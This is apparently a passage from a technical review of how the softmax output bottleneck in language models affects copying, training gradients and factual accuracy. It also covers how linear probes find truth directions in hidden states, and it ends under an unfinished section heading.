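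The generated text changed mainly in its names. The team had GPT-2 small continue Wikipedia articles and measured how much its words overlapped with the preceding text and with the real continuation. For proper nouns, overlap with the preceding text rose from 14.8% to 17.9%, and overlap with the real continuation from 7.5% to 8.2%. For all words, overlap with the real continuation rose only from 22.9% to 23.1%. The mixture of softmaxes, which avoids the rank limit without copying, raised the two proper-noun scores only to 15.5% and 7.7%.

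Another example is a sentence that lists plates, keys, scissors, toys and balloons and continues "I pick up the". The word "phone", which is not in the list, was among the five most likely next words for the standard layer with enlarged input, but not for the combined layer. The team counts "phone" as a hallucination, but it only contradicts the text, not a fact about the world.

### Whether summaries agree with their sources

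The most direct evidence on factual accuracy comes from summaries. The team fine-tuned two T5 models and two BART models, then scored their summaries with factCC, an automatic measure of whether a summary agrees with its source. The datasets contain news articles (CNN/DM and XSUM), book passages (BookSum) and chat dialogues (SAMSum). Each entry gives the score with the standard layer and then with a combined layer like GPT-2's, which can also copy from the source document.

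| Model | Parameters | CNN/DM | XSUM | BookSum | SAMSum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5-Small | 61M | 0.462 → 0.481 | 0.254 → 0.273 | 0.424 → 0.440 | 0.577 → 0.582 |
| BART-base | 140M | 0.479 → 0.483 | 0.241 → 0.242 | 0.414 → 0.420 | 0.567 → 0.575 |
| T5-Base | 224M | 0.478 → 0.487 | 0.249 → 0.260 | 0.424 → 0.432 | 0.574 → 0.573 |
| BART-large | 407M | 0.495 → 0.500 | 0.263 → 0.248 | 0.420 → 0.423 | 0.574 → 0.572 |

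Thirteen of the sixteen scores rose, but most of the changes are small, and they shrink as the models grow. The average change is +0.015 for T5-Small and −0.002 for BART-large. The team suggests that small models benefit more because more words interfere with the right ones in a smaller embedding space. Larger gains in small models fit the bottleneck account, but they would also fit a fix for any other weakness that is less severe in larger models.

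Measures of text quality usually rose along with factCC. On BookSum, for example, T5-Small's score on MAUVE, which compares the distribution of generated text with that of human text, rose from 0.328 to 0.418. These gains don't rule out a tradeoff, since relieving one could also raise both accuracy and fluency. But the standard models were worse on both, so there is no sign that they had been giving up accuracy for fluency.

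The exception is BART-large on XSUM. The combined layer brought its summaries closer to the human-written ones on the team's three other main measures, but factCC fell from 0.263 to 0.248. Three pointer networks from earlier research also lowered factCC, to between 0.255 and 0.258. This is the only result in the table that clearly looks like an exchange of accuracy for fluency, and it appeared when the team loosened the bottleneck. It comes from one dataset and one automatic score, and the team did no human evaluation, so it is too little evidence to support a theory.

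The team could not afford to retrain larger models, so they gave their examples to GPT-3.5, whose hidden states they estimated at about 12,000 numbers each. It rarely made GPT-2's mistakes. In the story about the jester, for example, it gave "queen" only a small probability. But its probabilities were still uneven, with about 67% for "woman", and reordering the objects in the list could change which one was most likely. The team concludes that a larger model reduces the softmax bottleneck but does not remove it.

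The examples don't support that conclusion well. Zucchet and colleagues proved that an even split among five words needs a width of only 10. The order of the list affects the hidden state but not the rows of the output layer, so the unevenness may well arise in the layers below. And if a model usually continues with "keys" and rarely with "balloons", its output isn't false, since both are valid continuations.

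### Other explanations for the gains

The experiments in *Revisiting the Architectures like Pointer Networks* support a narrower claim than the paper makes about factual errors. FactCC measures faithfulness to a source, which copying raises whether or not the source is right. If an article calls Sydney the capital of Australia, a summary that repeats the claim is faithful to the article but false. None of the experiments tests a model on facts missing from its input.

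Extra parameters may also explain part of the gain. The combined layer increases GPT-2 small from 125.0 million parameters to 136.8 million. The team plotted loss against the logarithm of model size and found that their layers still did better than standard models of the same size. As a rough estimate, a straight line between the two standard GPT-2 models gives a Wikipedia perplexity of about 23.9 for a standard model with 136.8 million parameters. Size alone could account for a little under half of the improvement from 24.28 to 23.42.

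Copying is a harder confound to remove, because the context partition gives special treatment to words that have already occurred, which are often right. Godey and Artzi retested the partitions in *Copy-Paste Language Models* (October 2026), training 135-million-parameter models from scratch on 20 billion tokens.

| Output layer | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| Standard softmax | 16.34 |
| Reranker partition | 16.58 |
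| Context partition, pointer and reranker | 16.33 |
| Context partition | 16.25 |
| Context partition and pointer | 16.19 |
| Copy-Paste head | 15.85 |

Repeated runs of the main models varied by only 0.015 to 0.037, so the reranker did make results worse. It is also the only partition that doesn't help the model copy. It directly targets crowding among likely words, as a fix for the softmax bottleneck should. The partitions that helped all concern words from the text. The retest is not an exact replication, because Godey and Artzi used one reranker and left out the enlarged input, but it suggests that much of the 2023 gain came from copying.

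### Separating expression from training

The last row of the table is Godey and Artzi's own design. Their models keep the standard output layer and add a second one, the Copy-Paste head, which points at earlier positions in the text. The standard layer has one additional token that means "copy". Its probability, c, determines how much weight the head gets. The head can also decline to copy, with probability s, by pointing at a dummy position. The prediction is then

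p(v) = (1 − λ)·p_LM(v) + λ·p_CP(v), with λ = c·(1 − s)

where p_LM comes from the standard layer and p_CP adds up the weight on all earlier positions that hold token v. The model learns when to copy from the ordinary next-token loss alone.

In one of two experiments on why this helps, Godey and Artzi blocked the training signal that flows from the head back into the other layers. The blocked and unblocked models have the same architecture, so they can express the same distributions. But the blocked model reached a perplexity of 16.22, compared with 15.85 for the unblocked model and 16.34 for the standard one (lower is better). About three quarters of the improvement over the standard model therefore came from better training of the layers below the head, rather than from which distributions the model could express.

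The other experiment used models trained on single bytes. Their vocabulary has 257 entries, fewer than the 576 numbers in the hidden state, so the output layer is not a bottleneck. The head did not improve these models, although they still used it to copy. This strengthens the case that the narrow layer affects the loss. Together with the result from the blocked model, it suggests that the harm comes mostly through the gradient bottleneck, whereas premise 2 is about distributions that a model cannot express.

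Tests of knowledge give premise 2 even less support. Godey and Artzi compared 1.7-billion-parameter models with and without the head, using three kinds of attention and three sets of multiple-choice science questions. With the head, accuracy rose in five of the nine comparisons and fell in four. The largest change was a drop from 69.3% to 66.5% on the easier ARC questions. On LAMBADA, where the model must predict the last word of a passage and that word has often appeared earlier, accuracy rose by 2.5 to 4 points in all three comparisons.

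The head is even more useful for finding something in a long text. Godey and Artzi hid a seven-digit number in filler text of up to 64,000 tokens and asked for it at the end. Models whose attention covers only the last 256 tokens found it 14% of the time without the head and 99% of the time with it. A model that can copy this well is likely to be more faithful to a supplied document, for example one found through retrieval, which improves factual accuracy if the document is correct. The science results suggest that the head does little for accuracy when the model has no document to draw on.

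### Raising the rank without copying

*MultiHashFormer* (Xue, Yamaguchi and Aletras, 2026) introduces an output layer that raises the rank without copying, which would make it a cleaner test. Every token gets a signature of three or four numbers, so "cat" might be 12, 40, 56. The model predicts the numbers one at a time and updates its hidden state after each. A token's score is the sum of the log-probabilities of its numbers. If a signature has H numbers, each with B possible values, and the model has width d, the rank limit rises from d to the smaller of B and H·d. For the one-billion-parameter model, the limit rises from 2,048 to 6,144 with three numbers per signature, or to 8,192 with four.

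The version with three numbers has as many parameters as the standard model, which makes for the fairest comparison.

| Test (accuracy in %, 1B parameters) | Standard | Three numbers | Four numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 30.4 | 35.8 | 35.3 |
| ARC-Easy (science) | 59.9 | 62.0 | 64.4 |
| SciQ (science) | 69.9 | 68.3 | 70.2 |
| OpenBookQA (science) | 31.6 | 34.0 | 29.8 |

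These results support the bottleneck account more than the Copy-Paste head's do, because scores on two of the three science tests improved at equal model size. At three billion parameters, the version with four numbers beat the standard model on all ten of the team's main tests and raised the SciQ score from 64.8% to 70.6%. Xue and colleagues attribute the gains mainly to the higher rank.

That may be right, but several details count against it. The signatures also change how the model processes its input, because tokens whose signatures have a number in common share parameters. The gains were least consistent at 100 million parameters, where the width is only 768 and easing a rank limit should help most. Xue and colleagues attribute this to the small model's shallow depth and narrow hidden states, which make similar signatures harder to tell apart. The baseline at three billion parameters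 also looks weak. It scored five points lower on SciQ than the standard model a third of its size, which inflates the apparent benefit of the new design. The team had the resources for only one training run per configuration at the two larger sizes.

### Weight tying and vocabulary size

Many models use weight tying, which saves memory by using one matrix both as the output layer and as the table that turns input tokens into vectors. Tying does not change the rank limit, because the output layer keeps the same shape. But each row has to serve two purposes, which could make good rows harder to learn. Chang, McCallum and their colleagues suspect that tying is why the mixture of softmaxes did worse on their template sentences in 2023 than in 2022. The 2026 experiments cannot settle whether tying does harm, because Godey and Artzi tied the weights in all their main models, and Xue and colleagues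 tied them in both their new models and their baselines.

A larger vocabulary at the same width gives the model more tokens per dimension. In *Copy-Paste Language Models*, Godey and Artzi varied the vocabulary from 8,000 to 512,000 symbols in an artificial language where every text repeats one symbol. At the largest size, a standard model of width 576 predicted the symbol correctly only 34% of the time, while the model with the Copy-Paste head solved the task at every size. The failure shows that a large vocabulary can badly disrupt learning, but the task doesn't test factual accuracy because repeating a symbol requires no knowledge.

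Xue and colleagues came closer to a test of truthfulness. They expanded the vocabulary from 32,000 to 48,000 tokens to cover Arabic, Chinese and Hindi better, then tested the models on 22 multilingual tasks, including versions of TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tend to elicit common misconceptions. The new design beat the standard one on 12 tasks at one billion parameters and 13 at three billion, only slightly more than half. They do not discuss the TruthfulQA results separately. Both designs used the larger vocabulary, so the comparison does not measure the effect of vocabulary size.

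None of these studies changes only the output rank, weight tying or vocabulary size and then measures how often a model's own statements about the world are true. Godey and Artzi varied the output rank of models with two billion parameters, but their experiment was about learning. Multiple-choice questions are a poor substitute for open-ended ones here because the model only has to rank a few given options, which a narrow output layer can usually do.

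## How the output layer limits what a model learns

The Copy-Paste head helped mostly by improving the training of the layers below it. This fits Godey and Artzi's argument in *Lost in Backpropagation* that a narrow output layer does its main damage during training. If they are right, a model could learn too little even though its output layer can express every answer.

### What one training step can change

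Each step starts from an error on the logits. For every token, the error is the model's probability minus 1 if the token came next, and minus 0 if it didn't. If training could adjust the logits directly, it would move each one against its error. But the hidden state receives only

g_h = Wᵀ g

where g is the error and W is the output layer. In the "Canberra" example, this turned the error (−0.34, 0.24, 0.09, 0.004) into (−0.10, −0.25), so training pushes the hidden state by (0.10, 0.25). That changes the logits quite differently from a direct step.

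| Token | Direct step on the logits | Step on the hidden state |
|---|---|---|
| Canberra | +0.34 | +0.35 |
| Sydney | −0.24 | +0.10 |
| Melbourne | −0.09 | +0.25 |
| banana | −0.004 | −0.10 |

The step helps because Canberra's logit still rises relative to every other token's. But Melbourne's logit also rises when it should fall, because Melbourne's row in the output matrix points in a similar direction to the change in the hidden state.

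The error is the sum of two perpendicular parts. The first, (−0.12, 0.01, −0.13, −0.01), contributes to the gradient that reaches the hidden state. The second, (−0.22, 0.23, 0.22, 0.01), does not, because multiplying it by Wᵀ gives zero. This second part is 91% as long as the whole error, and its length is what Godey and Artzi mean when they write that the output layer destroys most of the gradient norm.

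Training also adjusts the output layer itself, which roughly doubles the maximum rank of the change one step can make to the logits. The logit matrix has rank at most d before and after the step, so the change has rank at most 2d, or 1,536 for GPT-2 small. The ideal change usually has a far higher rank. Godey and Artzi prove that the rank of the error matrix is close to the vocabulary size if most tokens occur somewhere as the only observed continuation of a context, as "earth" might after "down to". In that case, no single step can match the ideal change. The output layers that raise the rank of the predictions are also limited, because the signal they pass back to the d numbers in the hidden state still has only d entries.

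The theorem guarantees a mismatch but not a large one. In Pythia-1B, an open model with a billion parameters, fewer than 1,000 directions were enough to reproduce 70% of the logit gradient, while reproducing 99.9% took up to 30,000. A well-chosen output layer could therefore pass on much of the error. Trained output layers apparently don't, because they behave like random projections of the same rank and do not learn to preserve the dominant directions, according to *Gradient Bottleneck*, the page that accompanies Godey and Artzi's released models.

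### Lost norm and lost information

Godey and Artzi measured how much of the gradient is lost in five model families: GPT-2, Pythia, Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Qwen 3. In all of them, 95 to 99% of the gradient norm fell in the part that the output layer cancels. This percentage barely changed during the training of OLMo-2-1B.

If the cancelled part of the gradient is 95% as long as the full gradient, the surviving part is 31% as long, not 5%, because the two parts are perpendicular and their lengths combine by Pythagoras' theorem. If the cancelled part is 99% as long, the surviving part is 14% as long. These figures agree with the cosine similarity of roughly 0.1 to 0.3 that Godey and Artzi report between the surviving part and the full gradient.

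Even the corrected figure doesn't measure lost information. In a direct reply, *Does the LM Head Create a Harmful Gradient Bottleneck?*, Murugan (2026) points out that a hidden state with d entries can only move in d independent directions. It receives the exact derivative of the loss with respect to each entry. The cancelled part of the logit gradient describes changes to the logits that no small movement of the hidden state could produce.

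The cancelled part still contributes to learning through the update of the output layer, which is the error multiplied by the hidden state. In the toy model, this update alone would move the logits for "The capital of Australia is" in the ideal direction, although it would also alter the predictions for every other text. When Murugan removed the cancelled part from the output layer's updates in a small model that reads text byte by byte, the validation loss rose from 2.26 to 2.89. This did more harm than any other intervention on that model.

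Godey and Artzi measured the damage more directly. In trained models, they compared changing the logits directly with changing them through the hidden states, using steps of equal length in logit space. The direct change lowered the loss orders of magnitude more efficiently, and the gap narrowed as models got wider. But no useful network could match the direct change, which can raise each observed token's logit in its own context without affecting any other context. That amounts to memorising the batch. A network has to change weights that all its contexts share, which is what lets it generalise.

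### Two billion parameters, eight output ranks

The harm therefore has to be measured in training runs. Godey and Artzi gave eight models the same six-layer transformer of width 4,096 and changed only the output layer, because models of different widths would also differ in their number of parameters or layers. They built the output layer as a product of two matrices, which reduces the hidden state to r numbers and then expands those to 49,152 logits. The rank r doubled from one model to the next, from 32 to 4,096. Each model has about two billion parameters and was trained on about 11 billion tokens of educational web text.

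The loss was lower at every higher rank. The rank-4,096 model reached the rank-32 model's final loss after 700 million tokens, a sixteenth as many as the rank-32 model needed. The final test scores followed the same trend, though less consistently.

| Output rank | SciQ | ARC-Easy | ARC-Challenge | OpenBookQA | HellaSwag | LAMBADA perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 52.9 | 44.2 | 25.9 | 31.6 | 35.7 | 406.6 |
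| 64 | 61.0 | 47.5 | 28.6 | 32.2 | 37.7 | 129.7 |
| 128 | 64.4 | 50.4 | 26.3 | 33.2 | 38.5 | 73.2 |
| 256 | 71.7 | 54.9 | 28.8 | 32.2 | 39.8 | 47.9 |
| 512 | 69.7 | 54.6 | 30.3 | 33.2 | 41.0 | 43.3 |
| 1,024 | 73.8 | 55.8 | 29.9 | 33.6 | 41.4 | 38.1 |
| 2,048 | 73.8 | 55.2 | 30.2 | 34.0 | 42.1 | 37.6 |
| 4,096 | 71.3 | 56.5 | 31.1 | 34.4 | 42.6 | 37.3 |

The first four tests are multiple-choice science questions, scored in percent. HellaSwag tests whether a model can pick the plausible continuation of a scene. Most of the improvement comes below rank 1,024, and the 16-fold figure compares the two extremes. From rank 2,048 to 4,096, average accuracy, weighted by test size, rose by 0.55 points.

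A low-rank output layer restricts which distributions a model can express, and the loss depends on the whole distribution, so the page for the released models goes too far in attributing every gap between them to the gradient bottleneck alone. In *Why do small language models underperform?*, Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024) froze several finished language models and trained new output layers of limited rank on top. The frozen layers received no training signal in this experiment, so a poor signal could not have affected them. Predictions still got noticeably worse once the rank fell below about 1,000, the same range in which the 2026 models differ most.

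Murugan tried to separate the two effects. In one arm of the experiment, the model predicted with the full output layer and updated that layer normally, but the signal sent to earlier layers had a reduced rank. In another, the output layer itself had the reduced rank.

| Model | Rank kept | Increase in loss, reduced signal only | Increase in loss, reduced output layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byte-level, width 32 | 16 | 0.063 | 0.144 |
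| Byte-level, width 32 | 4 | 0.202 | 0.293 |
| 8,192-token vocabulary, width 96 | 48 | 0.059 | 0.180 |

Reducing the signal alone caused between a third and two thirds of the damage. These proportions may not hold for Godey and Artzi's models, which are almost 900 times larger than Murugan's largest and were trained on about 9,000 times as much text. Deleting directions from a correct gradient also makes it incorrect, so we would expect training to suffer. As Murugan acknowledges, this doesn't establish that adding a route for the cancelled part would help.

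Several attempts to add or improve a feedback route failed. Godey and Artzi tried pushing the output layer's columns closer to perpendicular, adding a loss term for misaligned updates, and sending the error back through a random matrix, and all three slowed training. Murugan added extra feedback routes, but they did no better than ordinary training with a well-chosen learning rate.

Two months after Murugan's reply, *Copy-Paste Language Models* reported that its Copy-Paste head keeps up to 85% of the gradient norm at early positions in a text, where the standard output layer loses over 99%. Models with the head also got better at predicting tokens they were very unlikely to copy, which suggests that the layers below had learned more in general. Because blocking the head's training signal removed most of its benefit, these results are the best evidence so far that models with a standard output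 layer miss some useful learning. However, the signal trains one particular skill, finding earlier words, and the largest model had 1.7 billion parameters.

### The repeated-symbol language

Godey and Artzi's most striking example is SpamLang, a language in which every text repeats one randomly drawn symbol. They first trained a transformer of width 576, with 106 million non-embedding parameters, on 64-token texts with vocabularies of up to 131,072 symbols. The circle construction shows that the output layer can express the solution at any vocabulary size. Yet the model learned the language less well as the vocabulary grew, and tying the weights made little difference.

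Murugan offers a simpler explanation, which is that the model saw too few separate texts for each symbol. Training used 5,000 batches of 128 texts, or about 4.9 texts per symbol at the largest vocabulary. Each symbol occurred roughly 300 times if every repetition is counted, but repetitions within a text add little new information. To test this, Murugan trained a simple network to map each symbol to another according to a fixed, shuffled list. With 128 texts of length 1 per symbol, the network learned the list perfectly. With two texts of length 64 per symbol, which contain the same number of tokens, it got 26.6% right.

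This weakens the example but doesn't refute it. A model has to learn a shuffled list entry by entry, whereas SpamLang follows one rule that a model might extend to symbols that rarely appeared in its training data. The Copy-Paste head's success at every vocabulary size doesn't settle the question, because when a text repeats a single symbol, copying from any earlier position gives the right answer. A better test would enlarge the vocabulary while keeping the number of separate texts per symbol constant.

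### Small models that get worse with training

Researchers first suspected that narrow output layers interfere with learning when they studied small models. Godey and colleagues examined the Pythia models, whose developers released many checkpoints from training. In models with up to 410 million parameters, the loss on text from the training corpus fell for most of the run and then rose again, a pattern the researchers call saturation. The 160-million-parameter model also got worse on other tests.

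| Test | Best checkpoint | Final checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| SciQ (accuracy in %) | 79.6 | 73.4 |
| ARC-Easy (accuracy in %) | 46.5 | 43.2 |
| StoryCloze (accuracy in %) | 59.6 | 57.2 |
| LAMBADA (accuracy in %) | 40.3 | 38.0 |
| WikiText (perplexity) | 30.5 | 33.4 |

Around the same time, the output layers of the smaller models changed abruptly. Their singular values, which measure how strongly a matrix acts along each of its independent directions, had been growing more equal, but then a few large ones came to dominate. Godey and colleagues attribute saturation to the difficulty of mapping a narrow hidden state to predictions that need a high rank. The timing supports this explanation but doesn't establish which change caused the other. *Gradient Dissent in Language Model Training and Saturation* (2024) describes another mechanism. One component of the gradient raises the logits of correct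 tokens and another lowers those of incorrect ones, and the two can become so opposed that progress on one undoes progress on the other.

The model's score fell by more points on SciQ than on StoryCloze, in which the model picks the better of two endings to a story. But guessing scores 25% on SciQ, which has four options per question, and 50% on StoryCloze. Measured from those baselines, the model lost about a ninth of its advantage over guessing on SciQ and a quarter on StoryCloze, so the larger point drop on SciQ doesn't show that knowledge declined before fluency.

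### Whether rare facts suffer most

Slow learning could still harm truthfulness more than fluency. Suppose a phrase or fact has to appear 20 times in the training data for a model to learn it, and a narrower output layer raises that number to 320. Both models would learn a common phrase that appears in millions of documents, but only the model with the wider layer would learn a treaty date that appears in 100. The narrower model would write a well-formed sentence with the wrong year.

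Godey and Artzi illustrate this with the signal that GPT-2 models would receive from the sentence "John Wayne was born on May 26th, 1907." After passing through the output layer, the signal still favoured "1907" most, but it also favoured neighbouring years and fragments such as "metry". A model trained on such a blurred signal could learn that a year belongs there before it learns which year. However, this is only one sentence, and Godey and Artzi did not test whether models trained this way confuse dates.

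None of these experiments compares how models learn rare facts with how they learn common phrasing, or includes a truthfulness benchmark such as TruthfulQA. The science scores are the nearest substitute. From rank 1,024 to 4,096, the range of real models, they show no consistent trend, while HellaSwag scores keep improving slightly. Small differences are weak evidence, since the rank-128 model's SciQ score dropped from 67.5 to 64.4 between 8.5 and 11 billion tokens of training.

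Very low ranks may hurt performance on some science tests more than on HellaSwag. The rank-64 model after 11 billion tokens and the rank-512 model after 5 billion both scored 37.7% on HellaSwag, but the rank-64 model scored lower on SciQ (61.0% against 72.9%) and ARC-Easy (47.5% against 53.4%). It did not do worse on the other two science tests. Its perplexity on LAMBADA, a word-prediction test, was also about twice as high (130 against 62), so it had fallen behind in ordinary prediction as well as in science. In a similar comparison between the rank-256 model at 11 billion tokens and the rank-512 model at 8.5 billion, the science scores were about the same on average.

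The released checkpoints would allow a proper test. One could pick a low-rank and a high-rank model with the same loss on ordinary text, test both on facts that occur 10, 100 or 10,000 times in the training data, and see whether the low-rank model does worse than the high-rank one on the rarest facts.

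## How truth is encoded inside a model and how many dimensions it takes

According to premise 3, truth competes with other features for room in the hidden states. The more dimensions truth needs, the more serious that competition could be. A feature that took up two dimensions would fit easily into almost any hidden state, unlike one that took up a thousand. Researchers have counted the dimensions of truth in several ways, and their answers range from one to a few dozen.

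### Finding a truth direction

Azaria and Mitchell (2023) trained a small neural network to judge statements true or false from a language model's hidden states, and it did better than the model's own predictions. Without using labels, Burns and colleagues (2023) took pairs of opposite statements and searched for a direction that gives each pair probabilities of being true that add up to one. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) plotted the hidden states of two LLaMA-2 models for simple, uncontroversial statements, such as ones that place a city in a country. The true statements separated from the false ones along the two directions of greatest variation.

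A toy model of width 2 is enough to compare the two usual ways of finding such a direction. Suppose a true statement adds (2, 0) to the hidden state and a false one adds (−2, 0). The topic adds (1, 1) if the statement is about a city and (−1, −1) if it is about an animal.

| Statement | Hidden state |
|---|---|
| True, about a city | (3, 1) |
| True, about an animal | (1, −1) |
| False, about a city | (−1, 1) |
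| False, about an animal | (−3, −1) |

The simpler method subtracts the average false state, (−2, 0), from the average true state, (2, 0). The difference, (4, 0), points exactly the way that truth moves the hidden state. The other method, logistic regression, looks for weights w and an offset b such that

p(true) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b)))

is high for the true statements and low for the false ones. Here it ends up pointing along (1, −1). The topic cancels out in that direction, which leaves a gap of 2.8 between the true and false statements, compared with 2 along the horizontal axis.

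Both directions classify all four statements correctly, but they have different effects when used to edit a hidden state. Adding the difference of means, (4, 0), to the state of the false statement about a city gives (3, 1), which belongs to a true statement about a city. Adding the logistic regression direction, (2, −2), gives (1, −1), which belongs to a true statement about an animal, so this edit also changes the subject. Marks and Tegmark describe this weakness of logistic regression. In their experiments, the two methods were about equally accurate, but the difference of means had more influence on the model's output.

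### Decoding and causal tests

A decoding test measures how well a probe can read truth from a model's hidden states. The usual score is the AUC, the probability that a random true statement scores higher than a random false one, so guessing gives 0.5. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested whether the probes were creating the truth direction. On statements about animals, their probes had an AUC of 1.0 with Llama-3.1-8B, but only 0.50 to 0.58 after the researchers replaced the model's weights with random ones. Training evidently produces the direction, and *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* describes one way it can do so.

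A causal test changes the hidden states and measures the effect on the output. Marks and Tegmark gave LLaMA-2-13B the false statement that Chicago is in Canada and had it complete the words "This statement is:". They then replaced one hidden state at a time with the corresponding state from a run in which the city was Toronto, and measured how far the odds shifted from "FALSE" to "TRUE". Three groups of hidden states shifted the odds: those at the city's name, those at the end of the statement, and those where the model gives its answer. The first group probably encodes the city and the last encodes the answer, so Marks and Tegmark looked for truth in the middle group.

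A network may not need the directions that a probe can read, so counting them does not always show how many the network uses. *Refit the Probe* (2026) removed directions until no linear probe could read a task's answer better than chance. In nine of ten cases, the network lost 78 to 98% of its advantage over guessing. The exception was a parity task, where 23 directions had to be removed but the network still solved the task as well as before. Presumably it still had the answer, or what it needed to work it out, in a form that linear probes miss.

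### One direction or two

Early truth probes often failed on the word "not". A probe trained on statements like "Paris is in France" could rank "Paris is not in France" above "Paris is not in Australia". Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024) explained this with two directions. A general truth direction separates true from false statements of either kind. A polarity direction also points toward truth in affirmative statements, but it points away from truth in negated ones. Both come from differences of means:

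t_A = mean(true affirmative) − mean(false affirmative)
t_N = mean(true negated) − mean(false negated)

The general direction is proportional to t_A + t_N, and the polarity direction to t_A − t_N.

*The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (Vicidomini, 2026) found the same structure in Qwen2.5-1.5B. The affirmative direction, t_A, had an AUC of 0.981 on affirmative statements but 0.079 on negated ones, so it usually ranked false negated statements above true ones. The general direction had an AUC of 0.954 on negated statements. The cosine between t_A and the negated direction, t_N, was −0.415. If the two have the same length, polarity accounts for 71% of the squared length of t_A and general truth for 29%. A probe trained only on affirmative statements would then mostly measure polarity.

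The second dimension may be needed only in some layers. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) measured how much of the truth-related variation each direction explains in Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers. At layer 7, the polarity direction explained about 38% and the general direction about 10%. At layer 12, the one Bürger and colleagues had analysed, each explained about 33%. After that, the general direction explained more than the polarity direction, whose share declined. Marks and Tegmark saw a similar change in LLaMA-2-13B, where statements and their negations separated in opposite directions in early layers and in the same direction in later ones.

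In *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026) give another reason to expect more than one direction: a model may have no information about whether a statement is true or false. They invented places, medicines and words to produce statements such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate." For each of 16 models, they trained one probe to pick out true statements, another for false ones and a third for statements that are neither. If truth and falsehood were exact opposites, the first two probes would point in exactly opposite directions. They tested this with the effective rank, a version of matrix rank that can take fractional values. For two directions of equal length, it is 1 if they are exactly opposite and 2 if they are perpendicular. It was 1.73 for a standard type of probe and 1.93 for a type they designed.

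These figures show that truth and falsehood are not mirror images, but they put no upper limit on the number of dimensions truth takes up, because two directions can't have a rank above 2 and the calculation leaves out the third probe. The causal results in the same study also differ from those of Marks and Tegmark. Of the four kinds of direction tested, the difference of means had the weakest effect on the probability of the correct word, about a third as large as the strongest.

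### Counts above two

In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for an upper limit on the number of useful dimensions in 11 models with 124 million to 14 billion parameters. They ranked directions by how strongly the hidden states varied with correctness along each one. They then trained probes on the first one, two, three and so on, up to 32, using TruthfulQA's questions about common misconceptions. For every model, the probes did best with two to eight dimensions. For GPT-2 small, the AUC was 0.758 with three dimensions and 0.621 with 32.

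Cho and colleagues infer that correctness is not spread over many directions, because adding directions made the probe worse. The inference is not safe, because TruthfulQA has only 817 questions, and a probe trained on so few examples can overfit even if each added direction carries some information about truth. The results for GPT-2 small suggest that some added directions do carry such information, since an ordinary probe on all 768 dimensions scored 0.80, better than the best small set of directions. For the 14-billion-parameter model, both scored 0.95.

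Their causal estimate of the number of dimensions is lower. In five models, they learned a rotation of the space of hidden states and then swapped some of the rotated coordinates between a correct and an incorrect answer. If those coordinates encode whether an answer is correct, the swap should reverse the model's judgment. Swapping between one and five coordinates worked best. Swapping 32 was usually only a little worse (0.935 against 0.944 in the three-billion-parameter Llama), so the result is better evidence that five coordinates are enough than that no others are involved. Cho and colleagues point out that steering and erasure cannot determine the number of dimensions. Removing a single direction can be enough to prevent every linear probe from detecting a yes-or-no property, even if the model represents it in eight dimensions.

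The number of dimensions rises when the statements cover different kinds of truth. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, tested Llama-3.3-70B on statements that are true by definition, by observation, by logic, in fiction or in ethics, and on several kinds of lying. They trained a probe on all the domains together, removed its direction from the hidden states, trained another probe on what was left, and repeated this. Five of these directions worked in every domain. After removing those, they extracted three directions shared by four of the five types of truth, six shared by three types, and four for each domain alone.

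For the five types of truth alone, that makes 34 directions, or 0.4% of the model's 8,192 dimensions. Ying and colleagues chose how many directions to extract at each stage, so 34 is not a measured minimum or maximum. As a rough comparison, the hidden states for all their data varied mainly along fewer than 100 dimensions, including variation unrelated to truth.

### Unfamiliar facts and mixed material

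Vicidomini proposes that the number of dimensions needed to encode truth depends on what a model knows. Using pairs of sentences such as "The Sun is a star" and "The Sun is a planet", Vicidomini finds the single direction that best captures the differences within pairs, then compares it with a linear probe that can use every dimension. If one direction held everything that a linear probe can read about truth, the two would score the same.

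For Qwen2.5-1.5B, the axis scored 0.938 and the full probe 0.989 on 45 pairs of well-known facts, a gap of 0.051. On CounterFact, which includes many obscure facts, the model completed only 32% of the statements correctly, and the gap was 0.062. Vicidomini concludes that truth becomes more diffuse as the share of unknown facts rises, and reports that the gap shrinks within each model family as knowledge grows. The CounterFact measurements only partly support this.

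| Model | Facts known | Single axis (AUC) | Full probe (AUC) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 28% | 0.705 | 0.762 | 0.057 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 32% | 0.792 | 0.854 | 0.062 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 38% | 0.831 | 0.882 | 0.051 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 36% | 0.690 | 0.831 | 0.141 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 42% | 0.785 | 0.903 | 0.118 |
| Granite 1B | 26% | 0.662 | 0.806 | 0.144 |
| Granite 3B | 34% | 0.682 | 0.832 | 0.150 |
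| Gemma-2-2B, instruction-tuned | 34% | 0.876 | 0.883 | 0.007 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 36% | 0.777 | 0.875 | 0.098 |

The evidence for this rule is weak, although the rule may be right. The Llama models follow it, but the Granite models, the Gemma models and the two smallest Qwen models do not. Most differences within families are also no larger than the sampling error of about 0.02 that Vicidomini gives for an AUC from 250 pairs.

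Mixing different kinds of material has a much clearer effect. When Vicidomini combined CounterFact with TruthfulQA, the axis's score for Qwen2.5-1.5B fell to 0.638 while the full probe still scored 0.841, which widened the gap between them to 0.203. This fits Ying and colleagues' finding that different kinds of truth have their own directions.

Punctuation affects how many dimensions truth appears to take. Vicidomini ended each sentence with a full stop and read the hidden state there. Without the full stop, the last token is the word that makes the sentence true or false, so the probes partly detected which word it was. The average gap across six models then fell from 0.094 to 0.016, making truth look more one-dimensional than it is.

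### How far one direction carries

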